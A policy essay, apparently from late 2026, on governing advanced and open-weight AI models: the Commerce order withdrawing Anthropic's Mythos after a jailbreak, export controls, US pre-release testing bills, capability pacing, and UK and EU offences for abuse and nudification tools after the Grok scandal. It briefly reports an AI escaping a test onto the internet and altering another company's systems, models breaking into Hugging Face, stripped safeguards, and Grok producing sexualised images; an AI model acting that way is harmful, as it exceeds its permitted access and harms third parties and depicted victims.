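The main factual objection is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The company also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw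 a model, no leading developer could release any model, because nobody knows how to build safeguards that withstand every attempt.

The order also cut off American customers, whom it was not meant to restrict, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries lost a tool they had been using for cyber defence. Some people suspected a political motive, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with a fair and transparent procedure.

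Others objected that stopping one model does little about the general rise in capability. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Model Panic* that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and gave foreign customers a reason not to depend on American models.

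Later events partly support this objection. Even if the Commerce Department had never lifted its order, people could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has comparable hacking capabilities, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos. But defenders could have used those months to repair flaws. The 26 June arrangement served this purpose better than the original order, because it gave Mythos to organisations with systems to defend and withheld it from the general public. The case for delay was weaker for a model like Fable, which already had strong safeguards.

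### Why the same order would fail against published weights

Fable had been available for three days when Lutnick's letter arrived. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, has more than 3 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights and people had downloaded them at that rate, there would have been about 300,000 downloads before the letter. Anthropic could have taken down its own files but could not have switched off the downloaded copies. The new classifier would not have helped either, since people running the model themselves could have left it out.

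Export law also treats published weights more leniently. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. Officials had judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights were greater than the risks.

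The rule therefore created an odd incentive, since a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one company abroad but not to publish them for the whole world. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This was sensible, because guarding a model's weights achieves little when a better model is free to download. But it meant a foreign developer could loosen the American controls by publishing a stronger model.

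The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". In June 2026, its list of controlled items had no entry for model weights, and the administration imposed a much broader restriction on Anthropic by letter.

Even without the 2025 rule, the export regulations generally exempt software already widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exemption, but it applies poorly to Fable because the public could use the model without possessing the software. The exemption applies much better to an open-weight model. A developer that publishes its weights could escape the practical reach of an order like Lutnick's and, quite possibly, the law behind it.

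As Khawam argued in September 2026, export controls need the right chokepoints. The June episode points to one, a developer that still holds the only copy of the weights. If officials had found a dangerous flaw in an unpublished model, they could have ordered the developer to keep the files on its servers during testing. But they would have had to act before publication, and they would have needed legal authority to treat the planned release as an export despite the exemption for published software. Officials could also order companies that rent out computers for running the model to refuse foreign customers, but this would revive the dispute over remote access, and customers with suitable hardware could run the model themselves.

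## United States proposals to restrict open-weight models and approve releases

The June order worked because Anthropic still held the weights of both models. By late July, officials in Washington were considering what to do about Chinese models that anyone could download, which no order to the developer could switch off. Members of Congress have since focused on the period before release, with bills that would have outsiders examine the most capable models. Most of these bills would also give the government some way to stop a dangerous model.

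### The July 2026 dispute

In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration weighed action against open-source models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. On 21 July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that distillation was theft and that the government could impose sanctions for it. Anthropic mentions reports that some officials also considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

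Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts the claim that Moonshot AI distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been online for little more than three weeks in total when Bessent spoke. This does not rule out that Moonshot AI used older Claude models. In June, Anthropic had told a Senate committee that another Chinese company, Alibaba, was behind the largest known distillation campaign against it.

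Nvidia, which sells chips for training and running AI models, organised an open letter against restrictions, dated 24 July. Microsoft, which also signed, published it as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories note that open-source software now supports most of the internet, and argue that open weights lower costs through competition and let customers control their own data. PPC Land reported 77 signatories in *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed late, after the press had reported their absence. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Anthropic was then the only leading developer that had declined.

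### Anthropic's proposals, and whether they amount to a ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". One of his two main fears is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for conquest or repression. The other is that somebody will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or biological attack, or that the model itself will behave dangerously.

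Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would help with neither. A government planning repression could train its model in secret and never publish it, and people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes three other measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stopping smuggling
- deterring industrial-scale distillation
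- mandatory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's claim is more plausible for hacking. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the defenders had commercial models restricted in exactly the skills they needed. OpenAI had reduced the same kind of restrictions on its own models for a test.

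In his full headline, Masnick says that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". This is unfair to what Amodei wrote, since he would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. But it is partly right about the third measure, because a developer could pass the test with filters and monitoring if it hosted its model, but not if it published the weights. The same is true of SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. The same rule would therefore stop open-weight releases at a lower level of capability than hosted ones.

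This would ban some open-weight models, and a larger share of new models as capabilities rose. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the models that failed were dangerous. Amodei says tests should settle this, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one way to make open weights safer. Mishcon de Reya supports exempting weaker models but thinks AI companies should not set the threshold alone. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so a strict threshold would hurt it less than it would hurt its rivals.

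The administration's voluntary safety review for advanced models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. This exclusion was a result of the campaign against restrictions, though the campaign's supporters may not have needed it. MacCarthy compares two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, which is hosted, got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting it skip the review for that reason. A review before release is more valuable for 1.2, because Meta could withdraw 1.1 if it later discovered a fault but could not withdraw published weights.

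### Where officials could enforce a restriction

Officials could enforce a restriction on published weights at several points, with different results.

Download sites are the most obvious place to enforce a restriction on open-weight models. If Hugging Face removed a model, most people would probably stop looking for it. The site would also have to find altered versions. It can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. Foreign sites could keep offering the files, and users could send them to each other directly.

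A rule for cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A provider can easily remove a model from its catalogue, but customers can also rent an empty machine and load their own files, and the provider would have to inspect those files to know what they contained. Hospitals and law firms that rent machines for confidential work would not welcome such inspections. The rule could keep a very large model away from people without expensive hardware until a smaller model could do the same things.

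A ban on business use would be fairly easy to enforce against big companies, which have auditors and much to lose. It could protect customers from insecure models and help American developers sell their own models. It would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, for the reason Amodei gives, and it could hurt some legitimate users. Mishcon de Reya says that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do some authorised security testing, because providers of hosted models regularly refuse such requests even when the tester has written permission.

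Government purchasing works in a similar way but with less compulsion. An agency can refuse to buy software that contains a particular model, and a contractor that wants the agency's business may then remove the model from all its products. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would rely on persuasion, by promoting American open-source models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Neither approach prevents people from obtaining a model.

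Laws are hardest to enforce on private machines, because no company stands between the user and the model, and police would usually need some other reason to search the computer. Even a law that applied at all the earlier points would leave copies on these machines, and a determined attacker would use those copies.

Mishcon de Reya concludes that chips are the only realistic target for export controls, because they are scarce and physically traceable. That is probably true if the goal is to prevent a capability from spreading, but controls at other points can still make a model less common. A government also has to restrict chips before a foreign developer trains the model, because the restrictions do nothing about models that already exist.

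### Whether a ban would bind only the law-abiding

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban on published weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download them. MacCarthy compares this with the slogan "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." He replies that many countries have banned guns anyway and are safer for it. Governments also ban child sexual abuse images and copyright infringement, although some people ignore both laws.

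MacCarthy adds that a banned model would not necessarily be easy to get. Attackers would need a platform like Hugging Face or the servers of a large cloud company, he says, and both are subject to American law. A ban would push such models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go.

Guns are a poor comparison in one respect, because replacing a seized gun takes materials and skill, while copying a file takes neither. The comparison with illegal images is closer because they are also files. Laws against them make them harder to find but don't remove them all. MacCarthy also overstates how much attackers depend on large companies. Somebody with suitable hardware can get the files from a friend or a foreign site without using Hugging Face or Amazon.

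Still, Peng's argument treats "bad actors" as a fixed group who will all go to whatever trouble is necessary. Some misuse is casual or unskilled. Suppose that 100 people would try to cause a disaster with a model if it were easy to find, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a ban puts off 90 of them, it falls to

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

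This is a large improvement if the 90 people who gave up were as dangerous as the ten who didn't. But a ban mostly deters people with little skill or patience, and the most capable attackers carry on. It should therefore work better against common crimes such as fraud, where the harm depends on how many people take part, than against a biological attack, which might need only one competent group.

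A related dispute is whether to require safeguards in open-weight models at all, given how easily people remove them. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy still thinks developers should have to include safeguards, and points out that fine-tuning can undo them in closed models too. His comparison omits that the host of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or cut off the customer. A better reason to require safeguards is that most businesses use a model more or less as they find it and would benefit from safeguards they have no wish to remove.

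### A safe harbour for American open weights

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would rather compete with Chinese models than ban them. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, 2026) starts from a request by the leading American developers, who want to cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models. Competitors who make such agreements risk antitrust lawsuits, so the developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for this cooperation.

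The institute would grant this protection only to developers that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. American companies now release open weights irregularly, so other firms cannot plan around them. The institute says this and price are the main reasons developers choose Chinese models. Many hosts can offer the same downloadable model, and competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

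The proposal could change which models American companies build on. It cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones, so a business that switched to an American model might get a safer product. But better safeguards would not stop a criminal who removes them, and that criminal would choose the most capable model available. The plan would increase the number of open-weight models, so its safety depends heavily on the evaluation. If evaluators compared each model only with Chinese models already available, they could approve a long series of small increases in risk.

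### Bills that would check models before release

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It came out of a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors turned the draft into a bill in only seven weeks. Anthropic circulated its own bill privately until Politico published a leaked copy in October. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another by September. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a discussion draft on 2 December.

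None of these is law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The proposals differ over who tests the models. FRONTIER would require outside evaluators to meet standards and hold licences. Anthropic's draft would only require them to register with the Commerce Department and would let them certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warns that evaluators would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Maloy says SAFE would bring in "an outside set of eyes". Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not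 agreed on who should run the tests, but Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

For an open-weight model, the evaluator's method matters as much as the licence. A useful law would require evaluators to fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and would pay for the time this takes, because an auditor competing on price has a strong incentive to skip it.

How a bill treats fine-tuned versions depends on its definitions. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the official summary of FRONTIER's parent draft, lists "material modification" and "frontier developer" among the draft's defined terms. A rule on modifications can work well for a developer that updates its own hosted model, because the developer knows when it has changed the model and can send the new version to an evaluator. It works badly for strangers who alter published weights,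 because officials cannot find them all. The original evaluation is therefore the best place to deal with their versions.

The proposals also differ on state law. FRONTIER would override the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, but not those on child safety. Anthropic's draft would go further and bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would override the suspension power in California's new AB 1. SAFE would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

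### When the government could block a model

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these figures match those in California's AI laws. California uses them to decide which risks developers must manage and report, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may intervene.

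The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

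Some of this is an understandable reaction to the June order, since a court would have asked to see the evidence. But waiting for a court to review the evidence might keep a dangerous hosted model online for days or weeks longer than it should be.

The drawback is much greater for open-weight models, mainly because the risk must be "imminent". Suppose an evaluator finds that an unpublished model could help a small group make a pathogen. A disaster is foreseeable if the developer publishes the weights, but nobody can say it is imminent, since the group might need a year to acquire materials and learn the techniques, so the court might well refuse an order. By the time an attack was imminent, an order could stop only further downloads from the developer. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but this would not help if the risk became imminent only after publication.

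SAFE may have the same difficulty. Jacobs describes its emergency power as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". If "immediate" means that harm must be about to happen, officials could use the power effectively on hosted models but hardly at all on open-weight ones. Congress could avoid this by treating publication itself as the danger, since publication makes the risk irreversible. Officials would then have to show that publication was near and that the model could cause grave harm, but would not have to predict when an attack would happen.

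The senators' plan would fit open weights better, at least in outline. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in court. The plan would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the final text followed that list, the government could be unable to block a slightly weaker open-weight model from another company, even though the model could not be recalled after release.

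After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording of its draft on state law. Its position on blocking has also changed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles that include evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. These measures would apply before there were finished weights to publish.

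### SAFE's limit on the growth of capabilities

SAFE would limit capability more directly than the other bills, since its draft would let the government set bounds on how fast capabilities grow. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, Beyer's office quotes a description of SAFE as the first bill to directly tackle "pacing" and recursive self-improvement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide.

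SAFE limits how fast model capabilities may grow, so the maximum level it permits rises over time, and a capability that is too advanced this year may be legal next year. The delay is meant to give defenders time to prepare. A rule that no public model may ever help with biological weapons would instead be permanent. SAFE also differs from California's proposed SB 27, which would restrict the computing that companies use for AI research, because SAFE limits the results of that research.

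Suppose developers measure capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and this length doubles every four months. After two years, models could complete tasks 64 times as long. If the government allowed only one doubling every eight months, models could complete tasks eight times as long after two years, a level they would otherwise have reached after one.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) says that governments will probably try pacing but that no one knows what it would involve. The example above leaves several choices unspecified. A model may improve slowly at writing software and suddenly at hacking, so an average can hide the change that matters. Officials would also have to decide whether the ceiling applied to each company separately or to all of them together. If each company could improve on its own last model only at a fixed rate, companies that had fallen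 behind could not legally catch up, which would protect the current leader. A common ceiling would let them improve as fast as they liked until they reached it.

Enforcement is harder still because developers cannot know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained and tested it. If a model exceeds the ceiling, the law can forbid its release or internal use, but somebody could still steal the weights. Developers would also have a reason to run weak tests, since a low score would keep the model legal. Inspectors can measure the computing used in training more reliably than capability, but a limit on computing would slowly lose its effect as training methods improved. A regulator would probably need both limits, with the computing limit as an early warning and the capability test as the final check.

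### Whether SAFE would end open-weight release

The growth bound in such a bill is unlikely to end open-weight release in the United States, though opponents could say that the bill would. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed models by some months, so a common ceiling would affect the closed models first. Developers could keep publishing weights for models below the ceiling, and those models might even be closer to the best available than before, because the leading developers would have slowed down.

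Three things could make the objection true. The government could set a much lower ceiling for open-weight models, perhaps for the reasonable reason that it can't correct a mistake. It could also require developers to keep control of every copy after release, which no publisher of weights can do. Or the bill's civil penalties could apply to harm caused by versions that other people had altered, which could lead a company's lawyers to advise against publication even where the law allowed it. SB 1047's opponents in California worried about similar provisions. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not mention open weights when they announced the outline, and they asked for comments on the text, so Congress could still settle the matter explicitly.

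SAFE would probably make it difficult to publish the weights of the most capable American models, but companies could still publish weaker ones. American companies already keep most of their strongest models closed for commercial reasons, so the immediate loss would be smaller than the objection implies. It would fall mainly on companies like Meta that want to compete by publishing their models.

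Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. If that lag continued, the capabilities of the best closed models on the day the president signed SAFE would appear in open-weight models 4 to 7 months later. People would then have been able to download them for between

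18 − 7 = 11 months and 18 − 4 = 14 months

before most of the measures applied. The same would happen to capabilities that first appeared in closed models up to 11 months after the signing. No order under SAFE could bring those copies back.

A new regulator needs time to hire staff, license evaluators and write rules. The European Commission did not gain its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until two years after the AI Act became law. But some duties take less time to prepare than others. Within a few months, Congress could make developers submit open-weight models to the government's existing testers at CAISI, and leave the more complicated rules until later. Open-weight models would come first because their release cannot be undone.

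### Models published abroad

A US approval requirement for model releases would apply to American developers, and Congress could extend it to foreign companies that sell hosted access in the United States. It would not stop Moonshot AI or DeepSeek from publishing weights on a server in China. MacCarthy accepts that jurisdiction is a bigger enforcement problem than open weights themselves.

He proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market, and using that condition as leverage in talks with China. The threat has some weight because, as Masnick notes, most leading Chinese developers also sell hosted access to their models. A developer might agree to testing before publication to keep its American customers, but one that earned its money elsewhere, or published weights to gain influence, would lose little by refusing.

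Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. Cooperation on hacking seems less likely, since governments use the same skills to spy on each other and may not want to give them up.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would also slow China down. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. How much this helps depends on how far Chinese developers rely on American work. Suppose that a bound halves the speed of American progress, and that Chinese open-weight models start six months behind. After t months, American models have made only t/2 months' worth of progress at the old speed. If Chinese developers need nothing from the United States and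 keep their old speed, they are at t − 6 months and catch up when

t/2 = t − 6, so t = 12 months.

If they depend completely on American models, they also progress half as fast. They remain behind by what used to be six months of progress, but that much progress now takes them a year, so the bound has doubled the open-weight lag.

The truth probably lies between these cases. Amodei says that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but cannot make them equal or better. If he is right, distillation alone would not take Chinese developers past American ones that had slowed down. Whether they pulled ahead would depend largely on their own research and chip supply. Masnick opposes restrictions on distillation, but he too expects any distilled model to be weaker than the original and to arrive later.

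A U.S. approval requirement can also do some good without foreign cooperation if the government gives defenders early access to a model while its release is delayed, as it did with Mythos 5 in June. If the requirement only keeps the model off the market, the first people to use such capabilities widely may be those who download a comparable foreign model.

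## Offences for tools made for abuse

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can no longer stop them from circulating, but it can make certain versions illegal to own or sell. British law already treats some other tools this way. Under the Fraud Act 2006, someone who supplies a device knowing that its purpose is fraud commits a crime even if nobody uses it. A shop that sells ordinary printers does not. In 2026 the UK Parliament created similar offences for AI models that produce sexual images of children and for "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of people into fake nude images.

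### The British offence

UK law already banned AI-made sexual images of children but not the models that offenders had specially trained to produce them, as a minister explained to the House of Lords in the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), recorded by Parallel Parliament.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap. Section 72 makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or for helping to create them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so a file of model weights counts. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act creates matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

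The Act became law in April 2026, but under its commencement section this offence takes effect only on a day that a minister chooses. By late August the government had not brought it into force.

A person has a defence if they received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they possessed or supplied it without knowing or having cause to suspect what it was. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the UK's communications regulator) and people investigating crime. A website that stores a user's upload commits an offence only if it knows what the file is and does not promptly remove it or block access to it. This gives download sites a strong reason to act on reports but little reason to search for such models themselves.

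The ban on possession matters most for published weights, because Parliament cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded. California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act put their duties on developers and other businesses, but this offence applies to a person with a copy at home. It would presumably cover someone who downloaded the model before the offence took effect and still has it afterwards.

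To enforce the offence, police still have to find the specially trained model. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will let border officers make travellers unlock their phones and laptops if they reasonably suspect that the devices contain abuse images. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the Act, officers can then scan a device in about 15 seconds, but the scan looks only for images already in a police database. It would not find a model, which officers would be more likely to discover during the full search that follows an arrest.

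The offence also covers British citizens and companies acting abroad. It does not cover a foreigner who sells such a model from another country, although a customer in Britain would break the law by possessing it.

### Telling a specialised model from a general one

If someone takes a general image model that a company has published, trains it further on abuse images and sells the result, the seller has adapted and supplied an illegal tool and the buyer possesses one. The company has committed no offence under section 72. The Home Office factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models to generate abuse images.

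Both models may have the same capability for the purposes of a capability limit, since a competent and determined user can turn the general model into the specialised one. The Act distinguishes them by what they were made or adapted for. The specialised part is often a small extra file that changes how a general model behaves. Police can treat that file as illegal while the general model remains legal on other people's computers.

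A court can infer a model's purpose from the training data, the file name, the seller's description and messages between seller and buyer. In some cases the purpose will be hard to dispute. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, discovered a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

A model fine-tuned to make legal adult pornography is a harder case. It may also produce illegal images more readily than the general model, but its maker can say that this was never the purpose. Someone who removes all of a model's refusals without mentioning any particular use can make the same defence. Prosecutors can partly answer it, because the Act doesn't require abuse to be a tool's only or main purpose. The British robot principles of 2010, by contrast, ruled out only robots designed "solely or primarily"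 to harm people.

A general model can also acquire the capability by accident. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 abuse images through LAION-5B, a public list of image links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Those developers did not intend to make an abuse tool, so the new offence would not apply to a model developed in the same way. Removing such images from the training data is still worthwhile, but the offence does not require it.

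### Permission to test

Without legal protection, nobody can safely test whether a model produces these images, because a successful test would create an illegal image. An outside expert who fine-tuned an open-weight model to measure the worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in other fields, might also commit the offence of adapting a tool.

Section 111 of the Act lets ministers solve this by giving authorised testers a defence. It has been in force since 29 June 2026 but protects nobody until ministers make regulations under it. Testers could then investigate whether someone had adapted a model for abuse, or whether a model "may be used to create" illegal material. A general-purpose model can meet the second description whatever its maker intended, so the Act would let testers measure a capability that it does not forbid.

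Section 111 covers the offence on child abuse tools but not the one on nudification tools. Most testers would not need a defence to the nudification offence, since merely possessing such a tool is legal. A tester who had to adapt one would need to persuade a court that the adaptation was for testing and not for use.

### Two bans on nudification tools

The British ban on nudification tools, in section 99 of the Act, took effect on 29 June 2026. Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a tool for producing fake intimate images, or offers to supply one, can be sent to prison for up to three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied it for that use, so a seller cannot avoid liability merely by calling the product a photo editor. Under the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, by contrast, much depends on the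 provider's stated intended purpose.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused meant any harm, which the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's memorandum on human rights, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), calls strict liability. The accused can avoid conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people making images without consent. In October the Home Office published guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

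The reasonable-steps defence suits a hosted service, which can check uploaded photographs, block requests and ban users. Someone who publishes weights can take steps only before release, and a court would have to decide whether a filter that users can delete is a reasonable step. For most general models, a court would not reach that question, because prosecutors would first have to show that the publisher supplied the model for use as a nudification tool.

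The European Union's ban goes further. It took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

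Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make such material, or if it offers one whose design or training makes that result "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and has not added reasonable and adequate safety measures. A general image generator not intended for this purpose can therefore be illegal in Europe. Businesses that merely use a system break the ban only if they use it specifically to make such material.

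This still requires safeguards rather than limiting capabilities, because a provider may offer a model that can make the images if the provider prevents people from using it to make them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

How the ban affects open-weight models depends on what counts as an "adequate" safeguard. If a safeguard only has to work when the user leaves it alone, a publisher could comply with a filter that anyone can delete in minutes. If it has to keep working when a user tries to remove it, no ordinary safeguard is enough, and the ban becomes close to a capability limit on image models. The Commission could settle this in its guidelines, which are open for consultation until 8 January 2027. It will also have to address files that contain only weights. The ban covers AI systems,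 and the Act treats a model as a component of a system, so a person who uploads only weights could argue that the ban does not apply to them.

### What regulators did about Grok

The European ban was in large part a response to the use of Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and it posted the altered pictures in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

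Grok was a general chatbot, so a law limited to tools made for abuse would have been a poor fit for it. Governments instead put pressure on the companies that ran it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access to Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, a British law on harmful content, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. X first limited image generation to paying customers. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

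The companies could make this change for every user because the model ran on their servers. They changed the safeguards, but not thoroughly, since Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised pictures of people from Grok in tests after the announcement.

The British government also brought into force an offence that Parliament had created in 2025, which makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. On 15 January a minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, and the offence took effect on 6 February. The law firm Mills & Reeve concluded that many of the Grok pictures would meet its definition. The offence applies to the user, whichever model they choose and wherever it runs.

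techUK's *Grok nudification and addressing online harms to women and girls*, an article from a technology trade body, said the scandal had raised questions about the Online Safety Act. One problem was that the Act did not clearly cover every chatbot. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers now have the power to make further rules on illegal AI-generated content. In Brussels, the European Parliament refused to agree to other changes to the AI Act without a nudification ban, as The Next Web reported in *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

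### American laws on images and tools

The main US federal law on the subject, the Take It Down Act of 2025, applies to people who publish images and platforms that host them, not to AI models. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a realistic AI-made one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

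This approach avoids any argument about what a tool is for, and it applies equally to images from hosted models, open-weight models and cameras. But it applies only once somebody publishes the image or threatens to. In Minnesota, a group of women learned that a man they knew had used a website to make fake nude pictures of them. They found that he had broken no law, because he had apparently not shared the pictures.

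Their case led to a Minnesota bill that, as proposed in 2025, would have required companies to disable nudification functions for people in the state. A company that failed to do so could have owed up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Some legal scholars doubted that the bill would survive a challenge under the First Amendment or under the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The penalty for downloads could have deterred companies from distributing nudification software, but it would have done nothing about copies that people already had.

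### Licences that forbid uses

Developers of open-weight models can forbid abuse through a licence. Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion in 2022 under a licence that lists forbidden uses, including exploiting or harming minors. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence also gives the developer the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, but the downloaded files contain no mechanism for doing so.

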